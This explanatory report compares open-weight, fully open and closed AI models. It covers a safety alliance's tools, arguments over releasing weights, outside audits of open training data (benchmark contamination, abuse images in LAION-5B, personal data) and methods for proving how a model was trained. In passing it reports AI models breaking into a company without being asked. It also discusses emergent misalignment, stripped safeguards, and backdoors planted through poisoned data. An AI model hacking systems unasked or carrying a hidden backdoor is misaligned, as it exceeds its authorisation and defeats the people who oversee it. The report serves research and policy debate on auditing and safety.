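| Shieldstral | Mistral | A safety classifier that handles more than one kind of input |
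| ADR (key components) | Uber | Reconstructs what an agent did, to help detect threats |

Some of the other tools on the list are older than the alliance. NVIDIA first published NeMo Guardrails, a package for enforcing rules on what a model may discuss, in 2023. The announcement also covers what the tools are for more than how well they work. Uber's system handles more than 200,000 agent sessions a day, so a large company relies on it, but that figure doesn't measure how many attacks it catches.

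The alliance's main joint project is the proposed Shared AI Findings Exchange (SAFE). Members would report AI incidents and near misses in confidence. A working group would then warn the people affected, look for recurring failures, and publish advice on preventing them. The Linux Foundation's *Proposing the SAFE Working Group* (2026) released the draft for public comment on 4 August. Although the alliance campaigns for openness, it expects to keep some information private, presumably because companies would not report their failures otherwise.

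The Stack reported that NVIDIA handed the alliance over to the Linux Foundation on 2 September, and that neither OpenAI nor Anthropic was a member. But a company can help defend open software while keeping its own models closed. In June, both companies and Google had joined Akrites, another Linux Foundation project, which finds and fixes flaws in widely used open-source software (Linux Foundation, 2026).

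### The case for keeping some models back

The letter's signatories admit that open weights carry "real and distinct risks", because a developer loses control of a model on release and modified copies are hard to trace. They say the benefits to defenders outweigh these risks, but don't say whether any model could be too dangerous to publish.

Seger, Dreksler and colleagues (2023), in *Open-Sourcing Highly Capable Foundation Models*, argue that some models will be. Most of the authors work at universities and research institutes. They call a model open-source if anyone can download its weights and architecture, so their argument applies to open-weight models as much as to fully open ones. It runs as follows:

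1. Some highly capable models will probably be able to contribute to extreme harm, for example by helping people build biological weapons or attack critical infrastructure.
2. Publishing the weights of such a model would probably help attackers more than defenders.
3. Developers can obtain many of the benefits of openness in less risky ways.
4. Therefore developers should not openly release some highly capable models, "at least not initially".

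By "highly capable" they mean a model that performs well across a broad range of mental tasks, often as well as a person or better. Their examples of extreme harm include tens of thousands of deaths and hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. They did not think the models of 2023 were that dangerous, and they accepted that openness had brought large net benefits until then. The first premise was a forecast, and it looks stronger for hacking now that OpenAI's models have broken into a real company without anyone asking them to, though the damage was far from extreme.

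The letter's signatories reject the second premise. Seger and colleagues agree with them that openness usually favours defenders in the case of ordinary software. Attackers can often find a flaw whether or not the code is public. Once somebody reports it, a programmer can usually write a patch that removes it completely, and automatic updates deliver the patch to users.

They think capable models are different at each of these steps. Few attackers could afford to train such a model, but many could afford to run one. Seger and colleagues estimate that Meta spent between $1.7 million and $3.4 million training the largest Llama 2 model, while a 750-word prompt costs at most six cents to run. Publishing the weights therefore spares attackers the largest expense. Developers also struggle to fix a model's flaws because nobody fully understands how it works inside, and their fixes are often partial.

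Even a good fix may not reach the people who want to misuse a model. An update to ordinary software usually benefits whoever installs it, but a safety update to a model often removes an ability, which gives these people a reason to keep the old version. They can also remove the safeguards. Users of Stable Diffusion, an image generator, could disable its safety filter by deleting one line of code, and fine-tuning can restore abilities that the developer had trained a model not to use. A company that offers fine-tuning through its own service can at least inspect the data that customers send.

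Seger and colleagues call this conclusion tentative and expect the balance to differ between models. Their reasoning is most convincing for harms that defenders can't quickly repair. It is less convincing for software flaws, because a model that helps attackers find flaws can also help the programmers who patch them. Which side gains more depends on who has the better model and how fast each side works.

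### Release is permanent

A developer that publishes a model's weights can't take them back. Seger and colleagues write that there is "no 'undo' function" if serious harm follows. After the Hugging Face break-in, OpenAI deactivated its prototype, encrypted it and restricted researchers' access to it. OpenAI could not have done this with copies on other people's machines.

A developer that waits can still publish later, once it has tested the model more thoroughly or society has built better defences, but it can't undo a release that came too early. When nobody knows how dangerous a model is, this is a good reason to hold it back for a time. It also counts against the open letter's proposal that protections should respond to "real and demonstrated harms", because by the time somebody has demonstrated a harm from open weights, other people already have copies.

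But while a developer waits, researchers and defenders go without the model, and another developer may publish one just as capable. Open-weight models trail closed ones so closely that a company that withholds its weights may give the world only a few more months to prepare. Software companies could use that time to fix many of the flaws that a new model can find, but a few months would help far less against a biological threat if defences take years to build. Delaying release for years would require most of the world's leading developers to cooperate, including those in China.

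The permanence of released weights worries Seger and colleagues, but it would also have protected Fable 5's customers in June. A developer that gives honest users permanent copies can't recall copies from attackers.

### Ways to share a model without publishing it

The third premise of the argument is that developers have safer ways to share a model. One is staged release, in which the developer offers a small version through its own service, watches how people use and misuse it, fixes what it can, and only then offers a larger one. If the developer has to add many safeguards along the way, that is a reason not to publish the weights, since attackers could remove those safeguards. But staged release makes users wait longer for the full model, and a less careful competitor can take the market.

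Developers can also give researchers more access than ordinary customers get. How much they need depends on the work:

- Researchers who measure what a model can do often need only to send it prompts.
- Alignment researchers, who try to make models follow people's intentions and values, usually have to fine-tune the model.
- Interpretability researchers, who study what happens inside a model, need nearly everything.

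A developer could meet some of these needs by offering a special research service and letting a few approved groups download the weights, but the weights can leak. Meta gave the first Llama model only to researchers it had approved, and a week later the weights were on the public internet.

Independence is a further problem. Seger and colleagues warn that a developer that decides who gets access, and what kind, also influences which questions researchers can ask. It may also choose an auditor who is unlikely to embarrass it. They suggest that an independent body decide who gets access, and that governments consider making audits compulsory for large and potentially dangerous models. Without such changes, researchers who depend on the developer's permission are a poor substitute for outsiders who can download the model and publish whatever they find.

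Developers can also keep a model closed while other people build open safety tools around it. A company can put an open guardrail between its staff and a closed chatbot, or check the chatbot's answers with a verifier such as HallOumi. Users can inspect and improve those tools even though they can't inspect the model. Such tools would not have helped Hugging Face's investigators, because the guardrails that stopped them belonged to the companies that ran the models.

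Publishing weights and disclosing training data are also separate decisions. A company could let independent auditors search a model's training data without releasing its weights, so attackers would get no copy of the model. The public would have to trust the auditors, and outside scientists could not build on the work, so this would address only part of the case for full openness. Seger and colleagues want developers, standards bodies and open-source communities to work out which combinations of components are safe to release, instead of treating a model as either open or closed.

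### Amodei's proposal to test every capable model

Anthropic did not sign the open letter, and some people accused it of wanting to ban open-weight models. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, denied this in a statement Anthropic published on 27 July. He said he had never supported a ban and called open-weight models without dangerous capabilities "a public good".

Amodei's greatest fear is that an authoritarian government will build more powerful AI than the United States has and use it for military dominance or repression. He considers it irrelevant whether such a government publishes the weights, since the most dangerous model might be one it trains in secret. His second fear is that people will use powerful models for cyberattacks or biological attacks, or that the models themselves will have serious alignment problems. He thinks open-weight models may carry more of this second risk than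 closed ones, because guardrails are hard to apply, nobody can monitor how the models are used, and the developer can't withdraw them. But he points out that barring American businesses from using Chinese models would not reduce this risk, because the attackers are unlikely to be legitimate American businesses.

Amodei recommends three policies instead. The US should keep powerful chips and chipmaking equipment out of China, act against industrial-scale distillation, and require safety tests for every sufficiently capable model, open or closed. Less capable models, such as those from universities and start-ups, would be exempt. He says the tests would have to be global to work, and hopes China would agree to some of them because biological weapons threaten it too.

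He also disputes the claim that wide access to AI necessarily helps defenders more than attackers. For example, he fears that a capable model could help someone quickly turn a virus into a weapon, while a defence would take years even if all went well. He wants tests to settle such questions before release.

Amodei's position is milder than that of Seger and colleagues, who expect some models to be too risky to publish. He says tests should establish whether open models pose a greater risk and whether developers can reduce it. He mentions research by Anthropic and AE Studio on training models in modules as one possible way to make open weights safer.

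The same test for every model may still be harder for open models to pass. A closed developer can pass by adding a filter to its service, but users can remove a filter from an open model, so its developer has to make the weights themselves safe. If testers also check what a model can do after someone has fine-tuned it for harm, as Seger and colleagues advise, many open-weight models that behave well as released might fail. Amodei did not say in the statement what should happen to a model that fails. If the developer may not publish it, his policy would in practice keep some models closed, though only after testing them.

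Amodei returned to the subject in August and questioned whether open weights spread power at all. In his view, they merely move it to whoever has the most chips and computing capacity, Fortune (2026) reported. Seger and colleagues had made a similar point, adding that a large company can build volunteers' improvements to its open model into its own products. But open weights do more than move power to those with the most chips. A hospital that runs a modest model on its own computers still has to buy the chips, but the seller can't read its records or change the model overnight.

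Both sides would profit from the policies they favour. NVIDIA sells the chips people need to run downloaded models, Microsoft and Amazon rent out computers for the same purpose, and many smaller signatories build products that would earn more if models were cheap. Anthropic sells access to closed models and loses customers when a free one is nearly as good. The Next Web's *The AI giants just broke with OpenAI and Anthropic on open weights* named OpenAI, Anthropic and Google as the companies that would gain most from a crackdown. OpenAI and Google then signed the letter, which Axios' *Anthropic's lonely island* (2026) said left Anthropic alone in defending a business model all three depend on. These interests are a reason to check each company's factual claims, but they don't show that any of them are false.

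### The facts on which the positions depend

People who want to open everything, people who would stop at weights and tools, and people who would hold some models back disagree partly about values, such as how much risk is worth taking for independence from large companies. They also disagree about facts, and several of these are open to investigation:

- **What can outsiders learn from training data, code and checkpoints that they can't learn from weights?** Landay and the Open Source Initiative need the answer to be "a great deal". If the weights reveal nearly as much, there is less reason to ask for more than the open letter does. If data matters most, auditors might need access to it even when a model stays closed.
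- **Can anybody check that a published recipe produced the finished model?** Without such a check, a user of a fully open model is still trusting the developer's word about where the weights came from. Regulators who test a model before release would have a related problem, since they need to know that the developer publishes the same model they tested.
- **How reliable are open verifiers and guardrails?** The alliance is relying on them, and so is anyone who hopes to make a closed model safer with open tools. Hugging Face's experience shows that a guardrail can fail by blocking too much as well as too little.
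- **How much harm does an open release add to what people could already do?** Researchers call this the marginal risk. If it is small even for the most capable models, the case for holding them back mostly disappears. If it is large, supporters of open weights and supporters of full openness both have to explain why the benefits are worth it.
- **Who can afford to build and study fully open models?** Publishing everything achieves little if only a few large companies have the computers and staff to make use of it. The same shortage would limit how much outside researchers could do with special access to a closed model.

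## What outsiders have found in open training data and checkpoints

Researchers have used open training data and checkpoints to observe how a model learns facts, to trace its sentences back to the training text, and to find test questions and illegal images in the data that developers had missed. They could not have done this with weights alone. But few people examine even the best-known datasets. Publishing a large portion of the web also exposes the people whose personal details are in it.

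### How a model learns and forgets facts

The OLMo experiment that the Open Source Initiative cites used invented facts, which could not have been in the model's earlier training data. In *How Do Large Language Models Acquire Factual Knowledge During Pretraining?*, Chang, Park and colleagues (2024) had GPT-4 write passages on subjects such as the fortieth government of Mars. GPT-4 also wrote 15 fill-in-the-blank questions for each passage, 1,800 in all. Five of the 15 repeated a sentence from the passage, five paraphrased one, and five required combining several sentences.

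The researchers then restarted OLMo's pretraining from checkpoints that Ai2 had saved after about 170 billion, 500 billion and 1.5 trillion tokens. They kept the original training text, but every 100 steps (a step is one update of the weights) they replaced a little of it with their own passages. In one version of the experiment the model got the same passage ten times, in another ten paraphrases, and in a third the passage only once.

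The probability that the model gave to the right answers jumped soon after each exposure and sank again as training continued on other text. To measure this forgetting, Chang and colleagues calculated how much of the gain was left:

share retained = (score now − score before the first exposure) ÷ (peak score after the last exposure − score before the first exposure)

The score is the logarithm of the probability of the right answer. The share of the gain that remains is 1 if the model has forgotten nothing and 0 if the whole gain is gone. This share fell quickly at first and then more slowly, dropping by about the same amount each time the number of steps since the peak doubled. Identical repeats produced a larger gain than paraphrases, but the model forgot them faster, so the two ended up at a similar level.

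A model with 7 billion parameters gained more from each exposure to a fact than one with 1 billion, but a model late in its pretraining gained no more than it had early on. Chang and colleagues hypothesize that models are bad at obscure facts because each fact comes up so rarely that the model forgets it before the next time, however long pretraining lasts. The measurements fit this hypothesis.

The experiment required the checkpoints, the original training text in its original order, and the optimiser states (the running totals that training software uses to calculate each update). Somebody with only the final weights could fine-tune the model on invented facts, but could not compare early pretraining with late pretraining. Minjoon Seo, one of the researchers, says in Ai2's *Studying how models learn* (2025) that OLMo was the only good enough model released with all three. Other fully open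 models exist, including EleutherAI's Pythia, so the claim depends on what counts as good enough. The experiment helped explain why removing duplicates from training data works. Developers were already removing them, and the experiment uncovered no fault for Ai2 to fix.

Other researchers have used Ai2's checkpoints for smaller questions. *A Positive Case for Faithfulness* (2026) compared OLMo 3 at different stages of training and found that the model's explanations of its answers became more faithful during post-training, the stages after pretraining, though this may not hold for other model families. *Tracing LLM Bias across Training* (2026) reports that one released OLMo 2 file did not match the checkpoint it should have come from according to Ai2's description. Outsiders could notice this only because Ai2 had published both the file and the checkpoint.

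### From a model's answer to its training text

Ai2 also built a tool that lets ordinary users search the training data. Liu, Blanton and colleagues (2025), in *OLMoTrace*, describe how it links a model's answer to matching documents:

1. It finds every passage in the answer that also appears word for word in the training data, ignoring passages that are part of a longer match.
2. It keeps the most distinctive passages, which are usually long or contain rare words.
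3. It retrieves up to ten documents for each passage.
4. It merges overlapping passages and documents that appear twice.
5. It ranks the documents by how closely they fit the whole conversation.

For the largest OLMo 2 model, the search covers 3.2 billion documents and 4.6 trillion tokens. Scanning all the text for every answer would take too long, so Ai2 sorted it in advance, much as a dictionary sorts words. The software can then find a phrase in about 40 steps for each section of the index. Searches took 4.46 seconds on average in a test on 98 conversations.

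OLMoTrace has led to at least one correction. Responses from a 13-billion-parameter OLMo 2 model gave its knowledge cutoff as August 2023, although its pretraining data stopped in December 2022. Liu (2025) explains in *Going beyond open data* that OLMoTrace turned up post-training examples containing the false date, and that Ai2 then removed such statements from the data for its 32-billion-parameter model. Tracing the error required data from every stage of training, since the pretraining text alone would not have explained it. Ai2's own staff found the mistake, and a closed developer could run the same kind of search on its private data, but publishing the data lets outsiders run it too.

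Liu and colleagues warn that a match doesn't prove that a document caused an answer. GPT-4o, which they used as a judge, rated the top-ranked document relevant in only 63.3% of the test conversations. The tool also misses reworded text. *Efficient and Scalable Provenance Tracking for LLM-Generated Code Snippets* (2026) tested it on programs with renamed variables. On snippets longer than 15 tokens, it ranked the true source much lower than a rival method did, because every new name interrupts the match. *SoftMatcha 2* (2026) offers a looser search for collections of this size, and lists 36 test questions that only it flagged as present in the training data.

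### Test questions in the training data

If a model trains on the questions from a test, its score on that test is misleading. Developers try to prevent this by removing exact or nearly exact copies before training, but outsiders rarely learn how well this works.

Because OLMo 3's training data is open, Spiesberger, Vazquez and colleagues could search it for texts close in meaning to questions from four tests (*Soft Contamination Means Benchmarks Test Shallow Generalization*, 2026). They searched all of the post-training data and a 1% sample of the pretraining data. For two programming tests, they had Google's Gemini judge whether a training example would teach a model to solve the question. Every problem in MBPP, a test of basic Python, had at least one such example, as did 75.9% of the problems from CodeForces, a site for programming contests. The best standard filter would have removed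 only 6.5% of the examples they found for CodeForces and almost none of those for MBPP.

False matches may have inflated these percentages. Gemini examined up to 100 candidates per question in each of five datasets, so even a false-alarm rate of a few percent could give nearly every question a match. Spiesberger and colleagues had a stronger version of Gemini recheck the matches to reduce this risk.

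Outsiders also found that OLMo 3's reinforcement learning data contained exact copies of at least 49.5% of the questions in ZebraLogic, a set of logic puzzles on which Ai2 had reported the model's score. The discovery came within a few months of the model's release and was possible because the post-training data was public. Ai2 has since fixed the error.

Spiesberger and colleagues also measured how much training on reworded questions raises test scores. They fine-tuned OLMo 3 on variations of half the questions in MuSR, a reasoning test. Accuracy rose from 66% to about 86%, even on the half whose variations the model had not seen. Accuracy did not improve on a related test, which suggests that the model improved at MuSR more than at reasoning in general. This evidence is weak, though, because OLMo 3 did little better than guessing on the related test.

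In a more realistic experiment, the researchers mixed the variations into ordinary training data at the rate they had estimated from OLMo 3's data, four examples in 10,000 for each question. OLMo 3 and two Qwen models trained this way scored 10 to 11 percentage points higher on unseen MuSR questions than the same models trained without the variations, though OLMo 3's lead came partly from the comparison model getting worse. Anybody can fine-tune Qwen with its weights alone, but the researchers needed open data to estimate a realistic rate.

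They add that it would be unfair to conclude that OLMo is unusually contaminated. Closed developers train on larger collections, which probably contain more copies of test questions, and outsiders can't count those copies. If readers trust OLMo's scores less because Ai2 let people check them, other developers have a reason to keep their data private.

### Abuse images in LAION-5B

The best-known audit of open data examined LAION-5B, a table of 5.8 billion links to images on the web, with captions and automatic ratings. LAION, a non-profit that builds open datasets, published it in 2022. Developers used parts of it to train image generators, including Stable Diffusion.

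David Thiel, chief technologist of the Stanford Internet Observatory, began checking the dataset for child sexual abuse material in September 2023. He told Hendrix (2023), in *Exposing the Rotten Reality of AI Training Data*, that someone outside Stanford had noticed suspicious content and could not get anyone to act.

The law forbade Thiel from looking for the images directly, so he selected the links that LAION's own ratings marked as most likely to be explicit and sent them to PhotoDNA. This Microsoft service compares an image's digital fingerprint with those of known abuse images. The Canadian Centre for Child Protection, which is legally allowed to view such material, checked the matches. Thiel then searched LAION-5B for similar images and repeated the process. His report, *Identifying and Eliminating CSAM in Generative ML Training Data and Models* (2023), also used fingerprints from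 an American child-protection centre.

He found 3,226 suspected abuse images, and outside organizations confirmed 1,008 of them, according to 404 Media's *Largest Dataset Powering AI Images Removed After Discovery of Child Sexual Abuse*. About 30% of the links he checked no longer worked, so developers who downloaded the images earlier may have collected more abuse images.

LAION withdrew the dataset on 19 December 2023, the day before the report came out. LAION (2024) complained that it had heard about the findings from a journalist, although Stanford had known of the problem for weeks or months and could have warned it first. In August 2024, LAION released a cleaned version, Re-LAION-5B. With help from child-protection organisations, it had compared the dataset with more than 16 million fingerprints and removed 2,236 matching links, including the 1,008 confirmed ones.

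LAION calls 2,236 an upper limit. But the comparison could detect only images those organisations already knew about, and many of the links were probably dead. Thiel guessed that the true number was two to five times what he had found.

A public record of the deleted links would have served as a directory of illegal images, so LAION hid them by also removing tens of millions of harmless links. The deletions did not change the models that people had already trained. Thiel thought those models did most of the harm, and estimated that thousands of them were based on Stable Diffusion 1.5. The company Runway later removed that model from Hugging Face, according to PetaPixel's *Major AI Image Dataset is Back Online After Being Pulled Over CSAM* (2024), but anyone who had downloaded it could keep using it.

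The published table of links made the audit possible. With only Stable Diffusion's weights, Thiel could have shown that the model could produce abuse images, but not that its training data contained any. He suspects that other image generators have the same problem to varying degrees.

### What each level of access allows

The table compares what outsiders can find out with a paid service, with downloaded weights, and with a full release.

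| Question | Paid service | Weights | Full release |
|---|---|---|---|
| How does the model answer test questions? | Yes, while that version stays online | Yes | Yes |
| What can it do after fine-tuning? | Only if the owner offers fine-tuning | Yes | Yes |
| What happens inside it as it answers? | No | Yes | Yes |
| Did it train on a particular text? | Weak indirect tests | Slightly better indirect tests | Yes, by searching the data |
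| Which training texts does an answer repeat? | No | No | Yes |
| When in pretraining did it learn something? | No | No | Yes, with checkpoints |

Having a model's weights is much better than using it through a paid service for studying its behaviour and inner workings, but not for studying its training data. Researchers have tried to infer from a model's outputs whether it was trained on a particular text. Zingg and colleagues report that such tests are generally weak on foundation models, and that having the weights makes them only marginally stronger.

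Some work that seems to require a full release needs only open weights. *Overtrained, Not Misaligned* (2026) is about emergent misalignment, in which fine-tuning a model on a narrow task makes it behave badly in general. In open models, the bad behaviour typically appeared after the model had learned at least three-quarters of the task, so stopping early could have prevented nearly all of it. Anyone who fine-tunes an open-weight model can save checkpoints and choose the best one. The researchers found no practical way to get such checkpoints from GPT-4o, a closed model. They slowed its training instead, which avoided 76.5% of the misalignment, and could only estimate how much more they would have avoided with checkpoints.

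### Whether many eyes find the faults

LAION-5B is weak evidence for the open-source saying that, with enough reviewers, somebody will find every bug. Thiel's audit came more than a year after the dataset's release. He said that people who worked with it had swapped stories about disturbing content, but nobody had measured the problem. Few people could have done the audit, because the law forbids searching for such images.

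Many people download open datasets, but mostly to train models. Hong, Hutson and colleagues (2025), in *A Common Pool of Privacy Problems*, studied CommonPool, a successor to LAION-5B with 12.8 billion images and captions. People had downloaded it and related datasets 2.2 million times. Yet Hong and colleagues believed their audit was one of the first to check such a dataset's contents against privacy law.

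A modern training collection is too large for people to read. Reading 250 words a minute for eight hours a day, 10,000 people would need about eight years to get through OLMo 2's training text once. Software is much faster, but the time it needs depends on the kind of search. Once someone has built an index, searching for an exact phrase takes seconds. Searching by meaning takes far more computation. Spiesberger and colleagues needed two days on eight of NVIDIA's H100 chips to process 260 gigabytes of text, and did not have the resources to include more than 1% of the pretraining data. At that rate, processing all of it would probably have taken the same chips about six months.

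An auditor also has to know what to look for. Thiel had fingerprints of known images, and Spiesberger and colleagues had lists of test questions. Someone who wonders whether anything is wrong with the data has no such starting point. Zingg and colleagues add that a few malicious documents can poison a model, and that an attacker can disguise them. They also argue that nobody can reliably predict a model's behaviour from its training data. The comparison with open-source software holds better for the code in a release. For instance, some models on Hugging Face have come with malicious loading scripts, which reviewers can spot as they would in any other software.

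So the "many eyes" are a few specialists with a precise question, enough computing power and, for some material, legal permission. They have still found serious faults, and they didn't need a developer's approval to start. Marone, who has studied whether models' knowledge is as recent as developers say, told Ai2 that open models gave his team confidence about what was in the training data, but that huge collections are still "very hard to analyze".

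A private audit could have caught some of the same faults. Thiel said LAION could have filtered out every known abuse image if it had consulted a child-safety organisation while building the dataset. A closed developer can consult one without publishing anything. But a developer can also ignore a warning, and the person who first raised the problem with LAION-5B was ignored. If the data is closed, nobody else can investigate the warning.

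### What open data exposes about private people

CommonPool contains credit card numbers and passport numbers, and Hong and colleagues estimate that it also contains at least 136,000 images of people's résumés. The download software blurs faces to protect privacy, but Hong and colleagues estimate that it missed at least 100 million images of real faces, and anyone downloading the dataset can turn the blurring off. The release also lists where in each image the software detected a face, which makes faces easier to extract.

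All of this was already somewhere on the web, but a résumé on a forgotten website is hard to find among billions of pages. Collecting it in a dataset removes some of that protection, and search tools remove more, because a stalker can use the same search as an auditor. Liu and colleagues acknowledge that OLMoTrace could make personal information in the training data easier to find.

People can ask for their data to be removed only if they know it is there. When one person found their medical records in LAION-5B, a member of LAION replied that the website hosting the images was responsible. LAION was more helpful during its clean-up, when Human Rights Watch reported 399 links that might reveal private details about children. LAION removed all the links that matched, though it could confirm a problem with only some. Neither a website nor LAION can delete copies that other people have already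 downloaded.

European data protection law generally covers personal information even if it is public, while California's law exempts much of what people have published themselves. Publishing training data makes it easier to prove that a developer used somebody's information. Zingg and colleagues say this legal uncertainty has already reduced the amount of open training data.

Keeping a dataset private stops strangers from searching it for people's personal details, but the developer still has those details and the model may reveal them. Researchers have extracted personal details that ChatGPT memorised in training, and the people concerned had no way to look themselves up in the training data. As a compromise, LAION requires anyone downloading Re-LAION-5B to state their affiliation and agree to conditions, which should discourage casual searches while still letting researchers inspect the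 data.

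## Whether anyone can check that a model was trained as its makers say

A search of OLMo 3's published data can show what the model learned from, but only if Ai2 trained it on that data. Nobody has given a reason to doubt that it did, but outsiders can't confirm it, and nearly every other fully open model has the same problem. A developer could leave a few documents out of the release, or change the weights after training, and publish everything else honestly. The OLMo 2 file that didn't match its checkpoint suggests that releases can also be inaccurate by mistake.

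In October 2026, Zingg and colleagues, whose university helped build the fully open model Apertus, argued that users of such models still have to trust the developer, mainly because they can't confirm that the published weights came from the published data and code. They also argued that users can't read the weights or the data the way a programmer reads source code.

### Software that anyone can rebuild

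Programmers write source code, and a program called a compiler turns it into the file that a computer runs. A dishonest company could publish harmless source code and distribute a file built from something else. To make this detectable, programmers can use reproducible builds, which hold constant everything that might vary between builds. Anyone can then compile the source code and compare the result with the distributed file bit by bit. If every bit matches, the file came from that source code. Users still have to trust the compiler and a few other tools, but they no longer have to take the company's word for what the file was built from.

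A matching file would mean little if nobody could understand the source code. A reviewer who finds that a program sends passwords to a stranger can point to the lines that do it. A company therefore takes a real risk by hiding such a feature in public code, even though reviewers miss bugs, sometimes for years.

Rebuilding a model to check how it was trained means repeating the training, which few organisations can afford, and the new weights would almost certainly differ from the old ones. Inspection is also difficult, because nobody can trace a particular behaviour to particular weights with any confidence, and the training data is too large to examine closely. Even a reviewer who found a backdoor in the data might be unable to blame the developer, because somebody else could have planted it on a web page that the developer collected.

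The table condenses the comparison that Zingg and colleagues draw.

| | Closed model | Fully open model | Open-source program |
|---|---|---|---|
| What users take on trust | Almost everything, including which model answers them | That the weights came from the published data and code, and that the data hides no backdoor | The compiler and other tools, and the quality of other people's reviews |
| What users can check | The model's answers | The weights, data and code, but not the link between them | The code, and that the program came from it |

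Supporters of openness might argue that a developer who publishes everything is unlikely to cheat, because somebody could notice. Zingg and colleagues reply that this deters a developer only if cheating is likely to be discovered. Cheating could come to light if a model recited a long passage that appears nowhere in its published data, which the developer would then have to explain. Outsiders can also repeat part of the training and see whether they get roughly the same result. These checks are more likely to expose a developer who secretly added a whole library than one who added only a few dozen documents, which may be enough to create a backdoor.

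### Why the same recipe gives different weights

Computers store most numbers with a limited number of digits and round after each operation. Suppose a machine keeps three significant digits and has to add 1,000, 4 and 4:

- If it starts with the large number, 1,000 + 4 makes 1,004, which it rounds to 1,000. Adding the second 4 gives 1,000 again.
- If it starts with the small numbers, 4 + 4 makes 8, and 1,000 + 8 makes 1,008, which it rounds to 1,010.

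The correct answer is 1,008, and the machine gives a different wrong answer depending on the order. Real computers work in binary, and the formats they use in training keep the equivalent of two to seven decimal digits. Their errors are often smaller but arise in the same way. Numbers stored like this are called floating-point numbers.

Training consists largely of very long sums. A GPU, the type of chip on which developers train most models, splits each sum into thousands of parts, adds up the parts at the same time and then combines the results. The order of the additions can change how the total is rounded, and that order depends on the chip, the software and the number of GPUs working together. Each training step starts from the weights that the previous step produced, so a difference in the last digit carries over into every later step. Two runs of the same recipe can therefore end with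 different weights, so an outsider who retrains a model and gets a different result can't tell whether the developer lied or the computer rounded differently.

### Ways to prove how a model was trained

Researchers have proposed several ways for a developer to prove its account of the training without anyone having to repeat the whole run:

- In proof-of-learning, the developer saves checkpoints during training, and a checker replays some of the stretches between them and accepts results that come close enough. Zingg and colleagues call the method fragile, and any allowance for rounding leaves room for a small deliberate change.
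- With a zero-knowledge proof, the developer produces a mathematical certificate that it did the declared calculation, without revealing the data or the weights. According to Xia, Xu and Wang (2026), in *Infrastructure for Verifiable AI*, certifying a single step of light fine-tuning takes two to four minutes for models with 3 to 13 billion parameters, about 1,000 times as long as the step itself.
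- In attested training, the developer trains the model in a sealed part of the hardware, which signs a report identifying the code, the data and the resulting weights. Users then have to trust the hardware's maker and the seal instead of the developer, and researchers have shown that it works only for small models and for fine-tuning.

Some researchers have tried the cheaper approach of looking in the model itself for signs that it learned from the declared data. *Training Witnesses* (Liu and Sharma, 2026) points out that a model can show every such sign and still have learned from other data as well. In the paper's tests, a method of this kind could not reliably detect added data, which a secret backdoor would require.

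Zero-knowledge proofs may become more practical. Existing ones need exact arithmetic, so they check a version of the model converted to simpler numbers rather than the calculation that the GPU performed. *Zero knowledge verification for frontier AI training is possible* (Peigné-Lefebvre, Nguyen and Wang, June 2026) proposes a system that would check the real floating-point results. The developer would record hashes of its intermediate results during training and later prove only the parts that an auditor picked. (A hash is a short string of characters computed from data, and in practice it changes if even one bit of the data changes.) The paper estimates that a working prototype would take about 36 months and that the system would raise training costs by less than 10%. Nobody has built the system yet, and the paper lists 13 unsolved problems.

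Other researchers test the finished model instead of verifying how it was trained. In *zkLLMPoT*, Liang, Guo and colleagues (2026) have the developer commit to a set of weights before the auditor chooses the test questions, then prove how the model scored without revealing the weights. The parts of the calculation they measured took 131 seconds to prove for a 13-billion-parameter model. The method could help a regulator confirm a claim about a closed model, since the developer can't tune the model to the test questions. But it doesn't show what the developer trained the model on.

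### How OPEN-1B makes each step repeatable

The most complete answer so far for a fully open model is OPEN-1B, a small language model that the company Gensyn released in September 2026. Gensyn runs a network to which anyone can contribute computing power. In December 2025, it began selling a digital token for payments on the network. Such a network needs a way to check work done on strangers' machines, so Gensyn has a commercial interest in the method.

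Donaghy, Wilcox and colleagues (2026), in *OPEN-1B*, distinguish between a calculation that gives the same result each time on one machine and a calculation that gives the same result on different kinds of machine. Common training software can already do the first. Gensyn wanted the second, so that a person with a home computer could check work done in a data centre. The method has four parts:

1. **A fixed order of operations.** Gensyn's software library, RepOps, adds numbers in the same order on every machine. It also removes smaller differences between chips. Apple's GPUs, for example, treat extremely small numbers as zero, while NVIDIA's normally keep them. RepOps makes all of them use zero.
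2. **One fixed stream of data.** The order in which a model sees its training text usually depends on how many GPUs share the work. Gensyn instead derived a single order from one starting number, 42, and cut the text into windows of 4,097 tokens. A cluster of 48 GPUs and a single laptop go through the same windows in the same order.
3. **A hash for every step.** The software computes a hash from the text used in the step, the weights, the optimiser state and the gradients (the calculated directions in which to change the weights). Gensyn published these hashes.
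4. **Replay of a single step.** An auditor loads the state of the model before the chosen step and has one machine do the work of all 48 GPUs in turn. The machine combines the results in the same order as the cluster did and updates the weights. If the new hash matches the published one, the step happened as declared.

Technical problems split Gensyn's training run into seven segments, each of which began from a saved checkpoint. The team had to repeat some steps, so it could compare their hashes with those from the first attempt. This tested whether the cluster could reproduce its own work, which is easier than reproducing it on another kind of chip.

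At the speed Gensyn's own GPUs reached, a single NVIDIA H100 would need about 15 minutes to replay a typical step and nearly two and a half years to replay the whole run. A home computer would be even slower. Donaghy and colleagues therefore want many volunteers to check different steps and together cover the run.

Users would then have to trust the volunteers, though less than they would have to trust Gensyn. If a volunteer reports a mismatch, anyone can replay that step to check it. A false report that a step passed is harder to catch, because other people have little reason to repeat the work. Gensyn could reduce this problem by having several people who don't know each other check every step.

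### What it cost

OPEN-1B has 1.61 billion parameters. Gensyn trained it on 400 billion tokens in 29.5 days, using six machines with eight H100s each. Without hashing, training was about five times slower than with standard software on the same cluster. Hashing added about six seconds to each step, which made training nearly seven times slower.

The comparison may also understate how much Gensyn's method slows training, because the six machines had a slow connection, which held back the standard software more than RepOps. On a single machine, where the connection didn't matter, standard training was 6.8 times as fast as RepOps, even without the hashing.

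Gensyn did much of the arithmetic with 8-bit whole numbers because the more usual 16-bit format would have taken about 1.6 times as long. The 8-bit arithmetic made OPEN-1B somewhat worse at predicting text than a version trained with standard software. Expense also limited the amount of training. Ai2 trained the similarly sized OLMo 2 1B on 4 trillion tokens, ten times as many. OLMo 2 performs better, averaging 31.9 on a set of tests compared with 25.4 for OPEN-1B, but nobody can fully audit it.

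The slowdown would add far more to the cost of training a large model. Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues use $100 million as a rough budget for training a model like the largest Llama 3.1. If training took five times as long on the same machines, it would cost about $400 million more. Zingg and colleagues consider this kind of training effective for models with about a billion parameters but not yet efficient enough for leading models.

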